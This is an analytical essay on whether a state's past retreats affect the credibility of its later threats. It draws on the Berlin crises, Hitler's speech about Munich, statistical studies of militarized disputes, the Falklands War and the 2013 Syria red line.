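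It is less certain that Khrushchev had been caught bluffing. George and Smoke point out that the 1958 note was ambiguous, because in one place it seemed to set a deadline only for the start of negotiations. Khrushchev privately interpreted it the same way two days later. Negotiations began in May 1959, so Western officials could have concluded that the ultimatum had partly worked. In August 1961 East Germany built the Berlin Wall, which stopped the flight of its citizens to the West and removed one of the main reasons for the Soviet demands. An official who saw the negotiations and the Wall as partial successes for Khrushchev would have had less reason to discount his next threat.

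Rising credibility also doesn't prove that the retreats did no harm. Growing Soviet power could have raised Soviet credibility by more than the unfulfilled threats lowered it. *Red lines and red herrings* therefore goes too far when it states that four years of backing down did no damage at all. Still, any reputational loss was too small to show in the overall trend, even though the adversary, its leader and the city in dispute had all stayed the same.

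### What Hitler said about Munich

The best-known evidence against Press is a remark by Adolf Hitler. On 22 August 1939, ten days before Germany invaded Poland, Hitler told his senior commanders why he expected the war to go well. In the translation published as *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, he says, "Our enemies are small fry. I saw them in Munich." Other translators use "worms" instead of "small fry".

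These two sentences, on a reputational reading, contain nearly the whole argument. Hitler had watched Neville Chamberlain and Édouard Daladier, the British and French prime ministers, give way at Munich and formed a low opinion of them. He then applied that opinion to the crisis over Poland, a different country with a different guarantee, and invaded. If he reasoned this way, the Allies suffered for their retreat over Czechoslovakia within a year.

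According to The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*, Press's answer is that Hitler and his generals based much of their reasoning on assessments of the military balance. The rest of the speech gives this considerable support. Hitler said that Britain could send at most three divisions to the Continent, that it had only 150 anti-aircraft guns and that its navy would not be substantially stronger before 1941 or 1942. He called French artillery obsolete. He said a blockade would fail because the Soviet Union, which was about to sign a non-aggression pact with Germany, would supply grain, coal and metals. He also thought that Britain and France had much to lose from a war and little to gain. The remark about Munich comes late in the speech, in a passage about the Allies' hope that the Soviet Union would turn against Germany.

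Yet some of Hitler's other reasons fit neither hypothesis neatly. He observed that Britain would not risk £8 million on arming Poland, though it had put £500 million into China, and inferred that it did not really want to support the Poles. This is a judgment about Britain's present interests, but he based it on past behaviour. He also complained that Germans had been telling English people that Britain lost its nerve over Czechoslovakia, and he blamed this for what he called the current British propaganda about rearmament. He apparently suspected that the British were trying to repair the impression they had left at Munich, so he discounted their new firmness.

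The speech is better evidence of what Hitler believed than of what caused the war. He said that he had decided in the spring to fight Poland, that German economic difficulties left him no choice and that his only fear was a last-minute proposal for mediation. He might therefore have attacked whatever he thought of Chamberlain. Although the speech was private, he was also trying, by his own account, to strengthen his commanders' confidence. He may have listed Allied weaknesses or mocked Allied leaders because his generals would find it convincing.

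A different version of the speech is more openly reputational. In the text that Fordham University reproduces, Hitler calls Daladier and Chamberlain "poor worms" and predicts that they "will be too cowardly to attack". Consider the Source New York's *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech* traces this version to the American journalist Louis Lochner and notes that it never served as evidence at the Nuremberg trials because it seemed unreliable. Some historians have since defended it. The speech's support for the reputation hypothesis therefore depends partly on which text one trusts. Hitler's confidence was misplaced in either version, since Britain and France declared war on 3 September.

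### What an archive can show

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that Press's method would tend to miss reputations even where they existed. Officials in a crisis concentrate on new information, such as what the other side has just said or where its troops are moving. They took the other side's record into account before the crisis began, so they have little reason to mention it.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also object to treating reputation and interests as rival explanations. In formal models, a retreat matters because observers infer from it that the defender places a low value on what is in dispute or finds fighting especially painful. A German official who concluded from Munich that Britain cared little about Eastern Europe might, for example, write in August 1939 only that Britain had no serious interest in Poland. A researcher counting the reasons in his memorandum would record a judgment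 about interests, even though it rested on what Britain had done the year before. Press briefly acknowledges that if officials used an adversary's record to assess its interests, that would be evidence for reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo complain that he mostly looked for officials who cited the record outright.

This objection is strongest against the argument from silence. It is weaker against the Berlin evidence, because officials who had quietly taken account of the Soviet retreats should have ended up with a lower estimate of Soviet credibility, unless something else raised it. Also, not every inference from past behaviour supports a reputation argument. Hitler had to carry a belief from one dispute to another when he drew on Munich, but not when he used the Polish loan to judge British interest in Poland.

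The reputation hypothesis also becomes impossible to refute with documents if references to the past count in its favour and silence doesn't count against it. A fairer test would start with the assessments that officials wrote before a crisis and in the months after an adversary's retreat. These might show officials lowering their estimate of the adversary's interests and giving the retreat as the reason. If many such assessments survived and none mentioned the retreats, believers in reputation would have to explain why. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo instead looked for the effects of reputation in counts of later disputes.

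Press's claim is narrower than some of his admirers suggest. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes a passage from *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the book that grew out of this research, in which he writes that power and interests drive credibility "at least during crises". That leaves open whether a record of firmness strengthens general deterrence.

Some people think that reputations survive in a limited form. He replies that a reputation will rarely be worth a war if past behaviour matters only when the next dispute is almost identical. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that such a dispute arises, and that fighting now would make a challenge in it 20 percentage points less likely. The expected benefit is then 2% of the harm the later challenge would do. A government might reasonably refuse a small concession for that, but it could hardly justify a war as large as the one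 it hopes to prevent. The calculation changes when the same adversary is almost certain to return to the same issue, as Khrushchev did over Berlin.

Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, defends the middle ground with a model of two successive disputes. She argues that governments cannot work out an adversary's resolve from power and interests alone, because part of it is hidden and the adversary has reasons to misrepresent it. Past behaviour can reveal something about the hidden part if enough of that part persists from one dispute to the next.

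Her model also implies, less intuitively, that reputations are most likely to matter when disputes are moderately similar. A government that gives in reveals its weakness, which hurts it more the more certain it is to be just as weak next time. Beyond some point, the challenger will not offer enough to make giving in worthwhile, so weak governments act like strong ones and observers learn nothing. This result is somewhat more favorable to reputation arguments than Press assumes in his rejoinder, though Sartori acknowledges that Press's negative findings come from repeated crises with Nazi Germany, where reputations should matter according to the wider research.

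### Why leaders believe in reputation

The political scientist Shiping Tang goes further than Mercer or Press. As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo summarise his argument, reputations for resolve cannot form at all because international politics is anarchic, in that no higher authority protects states from one another. Roughly, a prudent government cannot safely assume that an adversary will back down again, or that an ally will help again, whatever their records. But this describes how a cautious government should plan, and governments are not always cautious. In August 1939, Hitler bet that the West would probably stay out. Even a cautious government can prepare for the worst from every adversary while thinking some more likely to fight than others.

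If observers take so little notice of past behaviour, it is puzzling that leaders care so much about their own reputations. Press found American and British officials worrying constantly about their reputation during the same crises in which they ignored the Soviet Union's. Appealing to voters cannot be the whole explanation, because these officials were worrying in private. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* suggests that leaders assume their opponents are more aggressive and irrational than they are. They might then expect an enemy to exploit a retreat that they would have ignored if the roles were reversed.

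Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo count the puzzle against the critics, of whom only Tang has even a partial answer. They add that researchers have found reputations for honesty and for violence, and signs that reputation matters in alliances, government borrowing and economic sanctions, so it would be odd if willingness to fight were an exception. But it might be one if crises differ from each other more than loans do. A lender usually has the same question about each loan, whether the government will repay it, but a government that gave way over one territory may care far more about another.

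The Americans who watched Khrushchev let his deadlines pass had become more afraid of him by October 1962. This is evidence against the simplest solution, that leaders use their adversaries' records without noticing or mentioning it, and correctly expect their adversaries to do the same. If that were true, the Americans should have become less afraid.

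## The Falklands and two centuries of disputes: counting what follows a retreat

On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it had long claimed. Argentina's military rulers were confident that Britain would not fight for the islands. Britain sent a naval task force, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. About 900 people died.

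Part of the Argentine confidence came from what Britain had done elsewhere. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote the political scientist David Welch on how Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, understood the British record. He thought Britain had always preferred a deal to the use of force since the Suez crisis of 1956, when it invaded Egypt and then withdrew under American pressure. His latest example was Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where he believed Britain had abandoned its own subjects. The case shows all three links of a reputation argument: Costa Méndez formed a belief about Britain, he applied it to a different territory, and his government acted on it.

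According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, Argentine officials discussed Britain's past behaviour only before the invasion. Between the invasion and the arrival of the task force, they often said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but they made no significant reference to its record. A researcher who looked only at the crisis would have missed the earlier discussions, and Press's method would have counted the later remarks as judgments about interests.

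Most scholars think the junta invaded partly because it wanted a success abroad to distract from its troubles at home. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept this, but argue that the junta probably would not have invaded if it had judged British resolve correctly. The junta also had more direct evidence about that resolve than Suez or Rhodesia. In 1976 Argentina set up a base on Southern Thule, another British island in the South Atlantic, and Britain protested but left it there. In 1981 the British government announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, the navy's patrol ship in the region. Argentine officials could have concluded from these facts alone that Britain cared little about the Falklands.

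Costa Méndez's reading of the record was also selective. It omitted, for example, Britain's campaign in Borneo in the 1960s to defend Malaysia against Indonesia. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, an article in the online security magazine War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo write that the Argentines learned only after the invasion that the British did not think of the Falklands as a colony. They suggest that the invasion might never have happened if Britain had been resolute in the earlier cases. That may be true, but a British war in Rhodesia could easily have killed more people than the Falklands War did.

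### How to count retreats and challenges

One invasion cannot show whether retreats usually invite challenges. To find out, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. In each dispute, one country threatened, displayed or used force against another. The data set includes border violations as well as wars.

They arranged the data in directed pairs, so each pair of countries appears twice for every year, once with each country as the possible challenger. For 1982, one entry records whether Argentina started a dispute with Britain, and the other records whether Britain started one with Argentina. This separation matters because leaders who have retreated may pick fights to restore their image. If they had counted all the disputes of countries that had retreated, those fights would have looked like attempts by others to exploit weakness.

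Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo next had to decide which past acts should give a country a good or bad reputation. Many disputes end in a stalemate or compromise, which observers could interpret either way. Even a defeat can be ambiguous. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but it showed a good deal of resolve by attacking a stronger Israel. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore relied on the two outcomes they considered clearest. A country acquired a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it used force and won.

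They assumed that each reputation fades steadily over ten years. A country that yielded in 1970 has a score of 1 in 1971, 0.9 in 1972 and so on, down to 0 in 1981. They chose the ten-year limit for convenience, but they also tried other rates of decay.

They also built an alternative score that covers all of a country's recent disputes. Each dispute has a weight of 1 − k/10, where k is the number of years since it happened. The score is the total weight of the country's retreats minus that of its victories, divided by the total weight of all its disputes. It runs from −1, for a country that fought and won every time, to 1, for one that always yielded. If a country yielded two years ago and won a fight five years ago, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, so its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/1.3, or about 0.23. If the older dispute had ended in stalemate, the score would be 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62.

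Countries that retreat may differ from others in ways that also attract challenges. The authors used a statistical model to compare countries that were similar in other respects. It took account of the following:

- how unequal the two countries' capabilities were, and how large those capabilities were in total
- how democratic the less democratic of the two was
- whether they shared a border or had no more than 150 miles of water between them
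- whether they were allies
- whether one or both were major powers
- how many disputes the possible target had been in during the previous ten years

The number of recent disputes is especially important because a country that is active all over the world has more chances to retreat and to provoke someone. It could have a record of retreats and face many challenges even if nobody considered that record.

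### What followed a retreat

The main results compare the chance that a country faces a new challenge in a given year:

| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded the year before, compared with no retreat in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| Same comparison, taking account of the number of recent disputes | More than twice as high |
| Same comparison, leaving out the opponent to which the country yielded | About 60% higher |
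| Yielded over territory the year before, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory in ten years, compared with a victory the year before | 50% higher |

The drop from 2.5 to about two shows that part of the first figure came from some countries being more active than others. The remaining difference persisted when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used the alternative score, switched to a separate data set of international crises, counted only disputes in which people died, or left out prominent periods such as the Cold War. They describe the effect as slightly larger than the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair in which one country is a full autocracy, but smaller than the effects of many factors realists emphasise.

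The 60% figure matters most for Schelling's thesis that commitments are interdependent. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that countries outside the original dispute also became more likely to issue challenges, although the effect was weaker. If only the previous winner had issued new challenges, a retreat might affect only that relationship.

Retreats over other issues were much less strongly associated with new territorial challenges than retreats over territory were, and the association fell just short of statistical significance. The pattern was much the same in disputes over who should govern a country, but not in disputes over policy, perhaps because that category is so varied. A retreat thus seems to matter most for later disputes about the same kind of issue, which is roughly what Costa Méndez assumed when he reasoned from one colonial question to another.

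Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also asked whether a bad reputation disappears when the leader who retreated leaves office. They found no clear difference between countries that had kept the same leader and countries that had changed leaders. This suggests that a new president or prime minister inherits at least some of the old reputation, but it does not prove that they inherit all of it.

The evidence about victories is less secure than the evidence about retreats. The benefit of having won appeared only after controlling for the number of recent disputes, and was close to zero otherwise. The paper's explanation is reasonable. Countries that win wars tend to be active, and active countries face more challenges, so the two effects can cancel out. But the result for victories depends on that adjustment being right, whereas retreats are associated with new challenges with or without it.

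### Twice as likely is still unlikely

The size of a doubled risk depends on how large the risk was before. The 2,332 disputes average about 12 or 13 a year worldwide. Among 190 countries there are almost 36,000 possible pairs of challenger and target, so the chance that a particular country will challenge another in a given year is usually far below 1%. If that chance is 1 in 2,000, a retreat that doubles it adds, on average, one challenge from that country every 2,000 years.

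For neighbours with a history of conflict, the risk rises by more percentage points but does not double. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo calculated their multiples for a pair of countries with median characteristics, and most pairs are far apart and seldom quarrel. In their probit model, the same underlying shift produces a smaller multiple when the initial risk is higher. A shift that doubles a risk of 1 in 2,000 adds a twentieth of a percentage point, while the same shift would add about 4 points to a risk of 10%, raising it to about 14%.

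Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of challenging a country each year, and the effect of a retreat fades over ten years, the period assumed in the paper. The extra risk then adds up to about 0.2 challenges over the decade, or one for every five retreats. That additional challenge might be an invasion, a threat or a border violation. This risk might justify refusing a small concession, but seldom a war. The fifteenfold increase in territorial challenges also needs to be converted into a number of extra challenges, because it starts from a lower base than the risk of a challenge of any kind.

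Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo draw a similarly moderate conclusion. Writing in 2016, they doubted that protecting the American reputation would still justify a loss of life on the scale of the Korean War, since they thought the United States no longer had an adversary comparable to the Soviet Union. They also argue that reputation matters more to the United States than to most countries because it has commitments in several regions and can't concentrate its forces in all of them at once. For such a country, small risks from many possible challengers add up, and two simultaneous challenges may be much worse than two successive ones.

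### Whether the figures measure reputation

In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that the study does not measure reputation at all. She pointed out that a reputation consists of other countries' beliefs, whereas Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data record who won and who yielded. Inferring beliefs from those outcomes, she argued, requires assuming that all governments draw the same conclusions from a dispute and apply them in the same way years later. The parties to a conflict often disagree even about who won. In her view, the study shows only that countries that are good at winning disputes are less likely to fight later.

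She is right that the data record only a retreat and a later challenge, not what any government thought in between, so researchers can't use them to test formation and transfer separately. But if observers disagreed about what a retreat meant, that alone would tend to weaken the association between retreats and challenges. To explain why the association exists, she needs some other cause that makes the same countries both retreat and face challenges.

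Pfundstein Chamberlain's own research examined the narrower claim that a country must carry out its threats for later ones to work. She studied American attempts to compel other governments between 1945 and 2007 and found that the United States always followed through on such threats in crises. Yet after the Cold War its threats failed more often than they succeeded. Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein, for example, expected the United States to attack in 2003 and still refused to give in.

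She explains this by separating three kinds of resolve: willingness to start military action, to bear losses once the fighting has begun, and to inflict violence on the enemy. A country can be very willing to start military action but have little of the other two. When the United States can bomb a weak state at little risk or expense, its readiness to do so is little evidence of whether it would accept heavy casualties. Each threat it carried out from the air would then strengthen a reputation for starting military action, which its targets already took for granted, without changing their minds about the kinds of resolve that mattered to them.

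Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had already used Saddam as evidence for their side. According to their War on the Rocks article, he doubted that Americans would tolerate heavy losses because he had watched the United States leave Lebanon after an attack killed American marines in 1983. The United States' decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991, its withdrawal from Somalia and its caution over Kosovo reinforced this belief. Saddam therefore drew on the American record, but not on the part that Pfundstein Chamberlain counted.

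The two accounts are compatible. Saddam's case supports both the idea that reputations form and carry over and her warning that following through on threats may not produce the reputation a government wants. Like Costa Méndez, he mistakenly relied on a record of retreats and ended up in a war that he lost, with American troops taking Baghdad in April 2003.

### Weakness and other explanations

Weakness is the most obvious alternative cause. A weak country is more likely to yield, and other countries may challenge it because it is weak, regardless of how its last dispute ended. *Revisiting Reputation* controls for only part of this problem. It measures relative capabilities as the stronger country's share of the pair's total, so a target with a fifth of the capabilities gets the same value as a target with four-fifths. The model therefore does not directly account for whether the target is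 the weaker country.

One of the additional tests compares each pair of countries with itself at different times, which removes the influence of lasting features such as geography and should remove much of the influence of permanent weakness. Retreats still predicted later challenges, but the test does not rule out temporary weakness as an explanation. For example, if another country had challenged Russia in the year after Russia gave way over Bosnia, it might have been responding to the state of the Russian army and not to the retreat. An annual index of population, industry and military strength could easily miss temporary weakness of this kind.

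A country with several contested borders is more likely than others both to retreat over territory and to face a new challenge over it. The number of its recent disputes only roughly indicates how many neighbours claim its land. Some of the fifteenfold increase may therefore reflect those claims rather than beliefs about the country's resolve.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo acknowledge that a victory might reduce later challenges for reasons other than a reputation for resolve. It might give the victor a reputation for strength, or leave the defeated country unable to fight again. They tested the second possibility by leaving out the defeated opponent, and the apparent benefit of victory became slightly larger. This is probably because other countries learn the same lesson about the victor's ability to fight, but don't share the defeated country's grievance.

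Governments do not enter disputes or retreat at random, and it is hard to tell which way this distorts the results. If states stand firm because they expect more challenges, as Sechser found they tend to, the effect of retreating will look smaller than it is. But a government that expects trouble on several fronts may give way on one to concentrate on the others. It would then face more challenges after retreating, though the retreat had not caused them.

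Some concessions never enter the data because a government makes them before anyone threatens force. Costa Méndez relied on the examples of Suez and Rhodesia, but Suez would not count as a British retreat under the main coding, because Britain used force there, and the negotiated settlement in Rhodesia probably would not count either. Omissions like these put some countries with a reputation for weakness in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured difference too small.

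Together, these problems make it reasonable to doubt the exact multiples, especially the largest, but the association itself is harder to dismiss. An explanation based on weakness would have to account for the challenges from countries that had no part in the original dispute, and for the results when each pair is compared with itself over time.

### Earlier studies of crises

Political scientists had been counting such cases since the 1980s. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied crises in which one country threatened another's ally or partner and a defender tried to prevent an attack. As Fearon (2002) recounts in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they identified 58 such crises and judged that deterrence had succeeded in 34, or almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only 10 as proper examples. A statistical result could therefore depend heavily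 on who had classified the crises.

According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's summary, Huth and his co-authors found that countries that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in later dealings with the same opponent. Countries that had bullied their opponent often did worse as well. The second finding does not fit a simple reputation argument, in which a willingness to risk conflict should help. One possible reason is that bullying gives the opponent a grievance or convinces it that giving way will only bring more demands.

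Fearon found another problem in these studies. They grouped countries that had handled an earlier crisis in the best way with countries that had no earlier crisis with the same opponent. Countries of the second kind had no record of good bargaining, but they may have had easier relationships with their opponents. If so, comparisons with the combined group would make past mistakes look more harmful than they were. Fearon concluded that this had biased the results towards finding an effect of reputation.

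Other researchers' findings are hard to reconcile. Joseph Grieco found that countries that had failed to use force in a crisis were more likely to face another challenge from the same opponent, but countries that had been defeated were less likely to face one. Perhaps the victor already had what it wanted, or perhaps the defeated countries had shown that they would fight. Vesna Danilovic found that when major powers tried to protect other countries, the powers' interests in the dispute predicted success better than their reputations did.

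Danilovic's result is consistent with the later finding about retreats. She studied what determines the outcome once a major power is trying to deter an attack, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied how often new challenges arise. A reputation can prevent most crises and still be a poor predictor of who wins the ones that occur.

Methods also improved. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) turned Huth and Russett's reasoning into a formal model and analysed the data with it, so that each side's choice depended on what it expected the other to do. The results suggested that the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, alliances, arms sales, trade and the types of government involved influenced these choices. Many of these findings contradicted earlier work based on much the same theory.

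### How people judge resolve

An experiment can deal with the problem of weakness more directly. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment in which members of the American public judged how resolved countries were. Participants read descriptions of several features at once, and the researchers varied each feature at random.

Because the descriptions vary at random, countries with a record of retreat are, on average, as strong as countries with a record of firmness and have as much at stake. If participants think the countries that retreated are less resolved, the difference must come from the record.

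Kertzer and colleagues found that people relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, and for this reason described ordinary citizens as "intuitive deterrence theorists". Press was therefore right that people consider power and interests, but the participants also used past behaviour, even when they had other information about the dispute.

This is good evidence that people form beliefs about resolve from past actions and apply them to a new dispute. It is weaker evidence about governments, partly because the participants did not have to decide whether to start a war. They also read a short list on which an earlier retreat was as easy to see as the size of an army, whereas an official has to remember the retreat, decide that it is relevant and weigh it against many intelligence reports.

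The participants also judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies. Audience-cost theory predicts the opposite, since democratic leaders should find it harder to retreat from a public threat. Saddam similarly doubted democratic resolve, believing that Americans would not accept heavy casualties.

Kertzer and colleagues then ran a similar study with elite decision makers, who agreed with the public that democracies were less resolved and interpreted costly signals in much the same way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a related experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that sunk-cost and hand-tying signals both affected how leaders and the public judged resolve. These results make it less likely that the public reasons very differently from political leaders. But the agreement was about signals and types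 of government, so it only indirectly supports the idea that leaders also rely on a country's past retreats.

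## Syria's chemical weapons, 2013: a credibility claim neither side could prove

In the late summer of 2013, during the dispute over whether to bomb Syria, commentators cited research by Hopf, Mercer and Press as proof that the United States did not need to strike to keep its threats believable. According to *Selling Schelling Short*, an article on the dispute, senators and officials who wanted air strikes relied on the older view associated with Schelling. More than a decade later, the two sides still disagree about which view events proved right.

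### From the warning to Crimea

Syria's civil war began in 2011. On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama said in remarks published by the Atlantic Council that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a "red line for us" and would change his "calculus". The Los Angeles Times, in *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012), reported this as a red line for military intervention, although Obama had not said what he would do. Vice President Joe Biden had reportedly warned him against drawing such a line, fearing he would one day have to enforce it.

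Smaller chemical attacks followed, without an American military response. Then, on 21 August 2013, the Syrian army used the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people. *The Obama Doctrine* (Goldberg, 2016) describes the next ten days. Five American destroyers were ready to fire missiles, and Biden now argued that "big nations don't bluff". On 29 August the British Parliament refused to support an attack. On 30 August Secretary of State John Kerry gave a speech that strongly implied the United States would attack, but later that day Obama told his aides that he would ask Congress first. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, warned of serious and lasting damage to American credibility.

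Congress soon proved reluctant. At a summit in St Petersburg the following week, Obama told Russian President Vladimir Putin that no strike would be necessary if Putin made Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, give up his chemical weapons. Kerry suggested much the same in public, and Russia took up the offer. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and by June 2014 had handed over the last of its declared stockpile.

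The chemical attacks continued, and international investigators later blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. President Donald Trump responded to the sarin attack with missile strikes on a Syrian air base. A year later, after a chlorine attack in Douma, the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France.

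In February 2014, Ukraine's pro-Russian president fled Kyiv after months of protests. Within days Russian forces were taking control of Crimea, which Russia annexed in March.

### The case that restraint emboldened Russia

In his speech of 30 August, Kerry said that other countries were watching to see whether Syria could "get away with it", and that if it did, they too might put the world at greater risk. When Russia seized Crimea six months later, Obama's critics said that Putin had watched him back down over Syria and concluded that Russia could push further in Ukraine.

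There is fairly good evidence that some American allies formed a lower opinion of Obama. Goldberg reports that the crown prince of Abu Dhabi complained of an "untrustworthy" president. The Saudi ambassador, who had predicted that Obama would definitely strike, told his superiors after the reversal that Iran was now the great power of the Middle East. These reactions fit Mercer's prediction that allies attribute an unwelcome retreat to character. But the Saudis had never trusted Obama, and the crown prince was already angry at him for abandoning Egypt's president in 2011. Goldberg reports what these allies said about Obama but does not trace any particular decision to their opinion of him.

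The reactions of Arab governments reveal little about how Putin reacted. Confirming the critics' account would require Russian records from before the seizure of Crimea showing that Putin or his advisers used Syria to predict the American response and went ahead partly because of that prediction. The account would look wrong if the records showed that they had never expected the United States to fight for Ukraine, which was outside NATO. No such records are public.

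Most of the available testimony is against the critics. The journalist Julia Ioffe asked Russians about the critics' theory in 2016, and The American Conservative's *Syria Hawks Were Completely Wrong About the ‘Red Line’ and Ukraine* quotes the answers. A foreign ministry source told her that the crises in Syria and Ukraine were not connected "in any way". Fyodor Lukyanov, an editor known for reflecting the Kremlin's view, called the link "absolutely made up". Michael McFaul, Obama's former ambassador in Moscow, thought Putin was responding to the collapse of the government in Kyiv, according to Hot Air's *The two events that turned Putin against the U.S.* (2014).

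All of these witnesses had a stake in the answer. Russian officials were unlikely to tell an American journalist that their president had exploited an opening, and there is no sign that the two she quoted took part in the decision. McFaul had worked for the president the critics blamed. Their testimony makes the critics' account less likely but can't rule it out.

Obama countered that Putin had invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and the United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq. Nobody, he said, thought Bush was too cautious about using force. The example shows that fighting in one region does not necessarily deter Russia in another. It is weaker evidence that reputation made no difference in 2014, because Putin might have reasoned in 2008 that the US army was too busy in Iraq to help Georgia.

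### The case that the threat worked

In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2016) regard the episode as an American success. In their account, Assad and Putin feared an air campaign, so Assad gave up weapons he valued. Kerry had said any strike would be "unbelievably small", but the two leaders could not count on that. NATO had bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 to make it withdraw from Kosovo, and a draft resolution in the Senate would have allowed up to 90 days of operations against Syria.

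Harvey and Mitton infer the role of reputation by elimination. Critics of the strike had argued that the American threat would not be credible because the United States had few interests in Syria. Assad and Putin evidently took it seriously anyway. Harvey and Mitton conclude that the threat was credible because of the American record in Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya.

This works only if nothing else could have made the threat credible. The destroyers were already in place, and a missile strike would have put few Americans at risk, so even a modest interest might have made the threat credible. Russia also had its own reasons to want a deal. Anixneuseis' *In Syria, Russia Falls Victim to Its Own Success* describes an agreement that spared Assad from American bombing, left him free to kill civilians by other means and let Russia present itself as the responsible power.

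Harvey and Mitton also use much the same record to explain opposite decisions. They think Assad ignored the 2012 warning partly because the United States had a reputation for avoiding casualties, and gave in a year later partly because it had a reputation for bombing. They reconcile the two with a tipping point. In Bosnia and Kosovo, they argue, the United States had tolerated a good deal of violence until one massacre went too far, and Assad misjudged how much he could get away with. This is plausible, but they located each tipping point after the event. They acknowledge that anyone who does not specify in advance how much each factor counts could explain any case in hindsight.

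Records of Syrian and Russian discussions in early September 2013 could settle much of this. Harvey and Mitton's argument would be stronger if the records showed Assad or Putin citing Kosovo as a reason to fear a long campaign, and weaker if they showed that the two leaders thought Congress had already made a strike unlikely and wanted the deal for other reasons. Harvey and Mitton cite no such records, writing instead that Russian officials "no doubt" explained the risk to Assad. Assad's government fell in December 2024, so researchers may eventually find an answer in Syrian papers.

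Gregory Miller, who reviewed the authors' book of the same title for Air University Press, is sympathetic to the idea that reputation matters but thinks the book offers too little evidence about what foreign leaders thought. He particularly objects to the claim that Obama's reputation grew, pointing out that Syria kept using chemical weapons and Russia invaded Crimea. The Crimea example assumes the disputed link between Syria and Ukraine.

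If Harvey and Mitton are right, the threat achieved a great deal without being carried out. That would be a reason to have made it, and would count against the commentators who called it useless, but it would not support Rice's warning that calling off the strike would do lasting damage. The success was also incomplete, because deterrence had already failed at Ghouta, and compellence removed the weapons Syria declared but did not end its use of gas.

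### The case that only interests mattered

Obama told Goldberg that Ukraine was a core interest for Russia but not for the United States, and that both governments knew it. On this view, Putin would have seized Crimea even if American missiles had hit Damascus. The argument applies Press's theory to a new case.

Russia moved into Crimea within days of losing a friendly government in Kyiv. Both accounts predict that timing, although it seems to favour Obama's. A reputation for weakness would not have given Putin a reason to want Crimea, but would have made taking it look less dangerous once he had one.

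Russian documents that discussed American interests without mentioning Syria would not settle the question. As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argued against Press, judgments about a country's interests may depend on its past behaviour. A better test would compare Russian forecasts, made before and after August 2013, of how the United States would respond to a crisis in Ukraine. If the forecasts did not change, Syria probably made little difference. If they shifted towards a weaker response and the forecasters cited Syria as the reason, Obama was wrong. No such forecasts are public either.

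### Obama's changing position

Obama had used a version of the credibility argument he later rejected. On 30 August 2013 he said that inaction would signal that the ban on chemical weapons did not mean much, which would endanger American security. A few days later, in remarks reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *Two Red Lines* (2013), he said "my credibility is not on the line" and that the credibility of the international community, America and Congress was at stake instead. Doran's *Pass the Fig Leaf, Please* (2014) reports that just before the Crimean crisis, Goldberg asked Obama whether Russia and Iran still thought him capable of using force. Obama answered by pointing to his threat to strike Syria.

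By 2016 Obama was "very proud" of having held back. Goldberg reports that Obama would argue inside the White House that bombing someone to prove a willingness to bomb was "just about the worst reason to use force". Obama blamed the Vietnam War on the desire to preserve credibility.

These positions are compatible, since a president can want others to believe his threats without thinking that belief is worth a war. But each also suited what Obama had to defend at the time. In explaining why he called off the strike, he put another reason ahead of credibility. He said missiles could not destroy the chemical weapons themselves, so Assad could survive the attack and boast that he had defied the United States. He also mentioned the United Nations inspectors still in Syria, the vote in London and the limits of presidential power.

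Obama's advisers still disagreed in hindsight. Kerry later dismissed the claim, which he had once made himself, that Obama should have bombed Syria to strengthen deterrence. Philip Gordon, who had advised Obama on the Middle East, came to think that Obama should have struck, according to Albright Stonebridge Group's *Senior Advisor Phil Gordon offers insights on U.S. policy*.

### Why these claims are hard to check

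In his speech of 30 August, Kerry said that one issue was whether Iran would feel emboldened to obtain nuclear weapons if the United States did nothing. He also mentioned North Korea, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and every other dictator or terrorist group that might consider using weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could check a claim about all of them, but a prediction that Iran would make a particular decision by a particular date could be tested. In November 2013, less than three months after Obama called off the strike, Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A prediction that Iran would refuse all limits that year would therefore have been wrong. This does not prove that Iran's leaders thought no less of Obama, because sanctions gave them a separate reason to agree.

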